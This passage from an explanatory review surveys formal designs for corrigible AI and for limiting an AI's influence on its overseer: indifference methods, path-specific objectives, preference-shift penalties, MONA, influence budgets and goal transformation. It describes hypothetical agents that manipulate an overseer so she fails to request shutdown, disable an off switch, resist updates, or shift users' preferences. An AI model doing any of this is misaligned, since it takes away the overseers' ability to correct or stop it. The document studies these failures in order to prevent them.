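- shutdown never leaves her below the neutral level on average.

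Even then, obedience is guaranteed only for requests the overseer actually makes. Causal indifference guarantees the full property if some obedient policy exists and the best policies are cautious and keep her vigilant. Both proofs therefore assume vigilance, and neither objective gives the agent a reason to make her vigilant.

In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, an agent can manipulate the overseer so that she sometimes fails to request shutdown when she wants it, and doing so slightly raises the agent's reward for the ordinary task. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her for this gain, however small, and then obey whatever she requests. Her average utility is −0.25, which is no better than shutdown. These agents aren't trying to change her request, but they have no reason to avoid changing it. They also have no reason to explain a plan to her or keep her in practice, since a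 better-informed request is worth no more to them.

### Ignoring gains that pass through her

The same idea can protect more than a request. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify how it should be and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective scores an action a by

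U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is how the delicate part would have developed after a default action ā. Causal indifference is a special case in which the delicate part is her request.

In the office-supplies example, a robot could turn someone with balanced tastes into someone who cares only about staples, making 90 staples worth 90 to her instead of 45. Under a path-specific objective whose default is to leave her alone, the staples are still worth 45. The robot does better by making 50 of each item, which is worth 50, and gains nothing by changing her.

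The agent may still change its overseer as a side effect, and it won't go out of its way to avoid doing so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add the condition that the system be stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but delicate system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because most people can think critically and are influenced from many directions. They don't know how to prove that a system is stable, and they point out that several earlier designs assumed stability without acknowledging it.

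An overseer's skill is probably not stable in this sense. If it fades without practice, an agent that just does its job well will erode it. Treating her skill as delicate would not help, because the objective would then ignore the benefits of keeping her in practice. It would also ignore the benefits of teaching, which come entirely from changes in the person taught.

Designers also need a causal model of how the agent affects the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't reveal these path-specific effects beyond a single time step.

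### Penalizing shifts in preference

Side effects can be limited only if someone measures them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting how a recommender system would change its users before anyone deploys it. In their model, a user's preferences at time t are a vector uₜ, and an item x is worth x·uₜ to her. They train the recommender to maximize

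E[xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·uₜʳⁿᵈ]

The first term measures the item's value under her current preferences, and the second measures it under her initial preferences. The third measures it under the preferences she would have developed if the recommender had shown her items at random, as a proxy for natural change. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ scale the last two terms, and all three terms had equal weight in the experiments.

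Real users' preferences can't be observed directly, so the experiment used simulated users who tended to adopt whatever preferences the recommendations would satisfy. Some preferences made users more predictable, which gave the recommender an incentive to push users toward them. The table shows the average value of the recommendations over a run, measured by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
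|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans far ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans far ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the farsighted recommender drove users' preferences to a single spot and showed them items that had slightly negative value under their original preferences. The penalty prevented most of this, but it also reduced value under users' current preferences by 30 percent, which is more than the "slight expense" the paper describes.

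A real platform would have to use records of what its users saw and chose to learn how they change. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories and used it in place of the true users. A penalized recommender trained this way scored 15.52, close to the 16.05 in the table. The network also ranked the penalized systems above the unpenalized ones. But it greatly overestimated the scores of the worst system, the farsighted recommender without a penalty. Its estimates were 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by natural ones, while the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09.

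The researchers designed the simulation so that a farsighted recommender would manipulate users, and they expect real people to change in more complicated ways. The penalty also applies to any change outside the list of safe ones, including changes a user would welcome. They argue that a system trained only on engagement already assigns a value of zero to changing people's preferences, and that a rough penalty is probably more accurate.

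### Approving plans one step at a time

A short horizon removes an agent's reason to make a sacrifice now to change someone later, but it also removes useful planning. The overseer can restore some of this planning by judging in advance how promising each step is. Designers then train the agent on her judgement but not on what happens afterwards. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2025 called MONA, for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

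Suppose sending a message loses the agent 1 point now but will make the overseer award it 5 extra points later. An agent trained to maximize its total points gains 4 by sending the message, while one trained to maximize only the points for each step loses 1, unless the overseer approves of the message for some other reason.

The method protects the overseer best when she judges a step before it affects her. Bob, in his natural state, would reject the first conspiracy video, and the AI would get no credit for his later enthusiasm. If his views changed anyway, he would start to approve such videos. The agent can also influence the overseer within a single step by describing a plan persuasively. It learns to take only steps she can recognize as promising, so it does worse as her skill declines. Hudson (2025) writes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that methods of this kind only partly make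 up for the performance lost through a short horizon.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran would allow an agent to change people's preferences within explicit limits. They compare the agent's policy π with a baseline policy π₀ and measure the gap between the average preferences that each leads to:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here d is a measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if

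Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

B is a total budget for influence, and the second limit is meant to control how fast that influence happens. The baseline depends on the setting. It might be minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. With the tutor as the baseline, an AI could change its students as much as the tutor would without using any of its budget.

These formulas don't yet match their verbal descriptions. They compare averages, so large changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide whether a person with balanced tastes (θ = 0.5) will come to care only about paperclips or only about staples. Her average θ is still 0.5, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full distributions of θ would detect this influence. The second limit caps the gap at each moment, so it would allow the whole permitted shift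 in one step. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. A shift of 0.1 that persists for ten steps uses up 1.0 of the budget, so an agent near its limit might have to reverse a change that the person was glad of.

Even a tight limit on the agent's influence may not protect an off switch. If the overseer values a plan at −0.05, raising that value by 0.1 is enough to turn her veto into an approval. The agent would gain the most by using its limited influence on close decisions, where people's preferences are probably easiest to change.

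Kanwal and Tran present the formulas as a starting point and leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline open. They add a separate rule that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences must not increase on average. Within the budget, this would let an agent change the person's mind by correcting a mistake but not by creating one.

### Putting control ahead of the task

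An agent could also treat control as a requirement that no amount of task success can outweigh. Carey and Everitt propose maximizing any reward R, with obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. If a shutdown instructable policy exists, this method finds one. It gives the agent a reason to keep the overseer informed whenever ignorance would stop her from making a request she should make. But it also permits anything the definition of shutdown instructability permits, including silence that leaves her vigilant only because she doesn't know what is wrong.

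Applying the constraints directly requires the overseer's true utility function, but Carey and Everitt suggest that existing methods might approximate the constraints without it. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the overseer, designers could train the agent to explain consequences, and interpretability tools might detect lies. To encourage caution, they suggest penalties that favor small or reversible effects. They expect some of these methods to fall short, because vigilance with probability one is a strict requirement.

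Nayebi's agent instead maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, in order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the human's verdict, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: minus any change the agent causes in whether the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it says is true of the world and its observations, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: minus the average change it causes in a range of other quantities.
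5. The task itself, with a score between −B and B.

The weights α₁ to α₅ have to decrease, and three further conditions keep lower priorities from outweighing higher ones:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅, where c is a negative constant that sets how small a side effect the agent must still avoid

If B is 1 and c is −0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. With these weights, an agent that acts alone instead of waiting loses 68 points on deference and can gain at most 67 on truthfulness, low impact and the task combined.

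The proof that the agent defers to its overseer holds whatever her error rate, so the agent would wait even for the toddler in the autonomous car. Unlike an assistance-game agent, it doesn't become less obedient as it grows more confident, but the design doesn't make her judgement more reliable.

The guarantees also weaken if the agent learns its scores imperfectly. Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure (acting without approval, lying or causing a side effect) is at most Cε, where ε measures errors in the learned scores and in planning. With the weights above, C is about 11, so if ε is 0.01 on a scale that runs to about 100 points, the upper bound is about 11 percent.

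Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, but only under very restrictive conditions. Each safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor. The margin that protects low impact is always less than α₄, and the weights add up to more than 4.5 times α₄, so γ must be below 0.1. The proof therefore covers only agents that value each round less than a tenth as much as the one before. Most changes in an overseer's skill or preferences happen over a longer period than such an agent plans for.

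Nayebi argues that the low-impact score blocks misleading but true statements when they lead toward irreversible outcomes. This works only if at least one of the quantities the score tracks reflects the harm. If none of them measures what the overseer believes or wants, an agent can persuade her with true statements without lowering its score.

### Accepting changes to the goal

Hudson modifies an existing goal G so that the agent no longer resists updates, including shutdown. One of Hudson's reasons for this is that developers' preferences may change after deployment, perhaps because an AI helped them think.

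The agent first gets a free option, with every action, to reject any update that arrives. Its reward for taking action a is then

R(s, a) = Q(s, a, reject) + δ · [1 if it accepts updates, 0 if not]

Q is the agent's prediction of how well G would go from state s if the agent rejected updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward, although Q can cover outcomes far in the future.

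In the example with a shutdown probability of 0.3, an agent with the original goal expects a reward of 7 if it leaves the button alone and accepts shutdown, 9 if it disables the button, and 10 if it can reject shutdown with no penalty. Under the new reward, with δ at 0.1, leaving the button alone and accepting shutdown is worth 10.1, while disabling the button is worth at most 9.1. The agent therefore accepts shutdown, but until then it works as if no one could shut it down.

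Hudson proves that this removes the incentive to avoid updates without making the agent worse at pursuing G before an update arrives. The proof assumes that the agent's goal doesn't itself affect how well G is satisfied, and that the world responds the same way to agents with different goals. Interfering with the update channel must also involve some sacrifice, because nothing discourages interference that requires none.

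Two small simulations supported the theory. In one, an agent crossed a grid where some tiles could send legitimate shutdown signals and others illegitimate ones. The agent with the transformed goal usually disabled only the illegitimate tile, as intended, and the alternatives almost never did. In the other, an agent picked fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit led to a change of goal. The transformed agent stayed closest to normal behavior. A large reward for being updated worked nearly as well, but with it the agent often ignored ripe fruit next to it and went looking for an update.

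The method should also discourage an agent from talking its developers out of an update, since persuasion takes effort and the agent gains nothing from avoiding the update. But it doesn't remove other reasons to influence people. If the original goal rewards an agent for showing Bob conspiracy theories, the transformed goal does too. Once Bob has changed, he won't ask for a correction, even though the agent would accept one. Hudson acknowledges that the method only makes the agent accept updates, and that the original goal has to give it reasons to keep people informed and make shutdown harmless. An agent may also do permanent damage before an update arrives, or work on tasks so far beyond human understanding that nobody knows what to change.

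### What she would have become without the agent

The table compares what information each design needs about the overseer, what it counts as not influencing her, and how it handles helpful influence.

| Design | Model of the human it needs | Baseline for "no influence" | Does it block teaching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | How her requests depend on the agent's behavior | She lets the agent continue | No, but gives no reason to teach |
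| Causal indifference | None of how she decides on a request | Her request is set from outside | No, but gives no reason to teach |
| Path-specific objective | How actions change the delicate part of her | What would follow a default action | Gives no credit for it |
| Preference-shift penalty | How her preferences change and guide her choices | Her initial preferences, and drift under random content | Penalizes it if it shifts her preferences |
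| Step-by-step approval | One who can tell which steps are promising | None | Only if she disapproves |
| Influence budget | Her preferences under two policies | Minimal intervention, or a human tutor | Only beyond the budget |
| Constrained optimization | Her utility, her information and her requests | None; compares outcomes with shutdown | No, and may require informing her |
| Nayebi's ranked scores | A vigilant one, for the proof of benefit | One step without the agent acting | Only if it affects the tracked quantities |
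| Hudson's transformation | None beyond recognizing a proper update | The agent rejects updates | No more than the original goal does |

Several of these baselines require an estimate of how the overseer would have changed without the agent, which is feasible over a few steps but gets harder with long use. Suppose her preference about an action would have changed sign with probability 0.05 each round if the agent had left her alone. The probability that she would still hold her original preference is 56 percent after 20 rounds and 51 percent after 40. If she originally rated the action +1, a path-specific objective would value it at only 0.12 after 20 rounds and 0.01 after 40, which gives the agent almost no guidance on what to do for her. The agent could ask her, but it may have shaped her answer. Correcting for that influence would require an estimate of how much the agent had changed her,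 which is what the baseline was meant to provide.

Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a user with someone who could see all the available content and choose freely among it. No such person exists, so they use random recommendations, which at least don't push users in any direction. They expect that records from many different past recommenders would help a model predict the effects of a new one, and they suggest checking its predictions against users' choices. But if everyone in the records has used recommendations for years, a model can predict their choices well and still be wrong about what they would be like without recommendations. A platform could withhold its system from a random group of people, but this would reveal only the average effect, and those people would still live among others who use it.

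Restarting the comparison at every step makes the estimate easier. In Nayebi's design, the baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing for one step from the current state. An earlier version of the paper instead compared each action with a world that stayed unchanged. Under that baseline, if one of the tracked quantities had reflected the overseer's preferences, the agent could have reduced its penalty by preventing her from changing her mind on her own. The baseline in the published version includes changes she would make on her own during the step.

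A baseline that restarts, however, includes all past influence. An agent that moves the overseer's preferences by 0.01 in each of 50 steps has moved them by 0.5, but no single comparison shows more than 0.01. The one-step comparison may also miss the effect of a remark that changes her mind a week later. Nayebi replies that the baseline depends on the environment, not on the agent's policy, and that separate monitors could estimate it. They would make it harder for the agent to distort the estimate, but they would have the same shortage of people to compare her with.

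Kanwal and Tran argue that leaving a person alone is not always the right baseline for judging an agent's influence. If someone is becoming addicted, a limit based on that baseline restricts help as much as harm. They also argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a tool that people use briefly might not need any model of their preferences.

An overseer's skill is easier to deal with than her preferences. An organization can test her skill without the agent and compare the result with her earlier performance, but no such test can show what she would have wanted without the agent's influence. Indifference and Hudson's transformation don't require an answer to that question because they apply only to a request or an update, but this also means they don't themselves protect her preferences.
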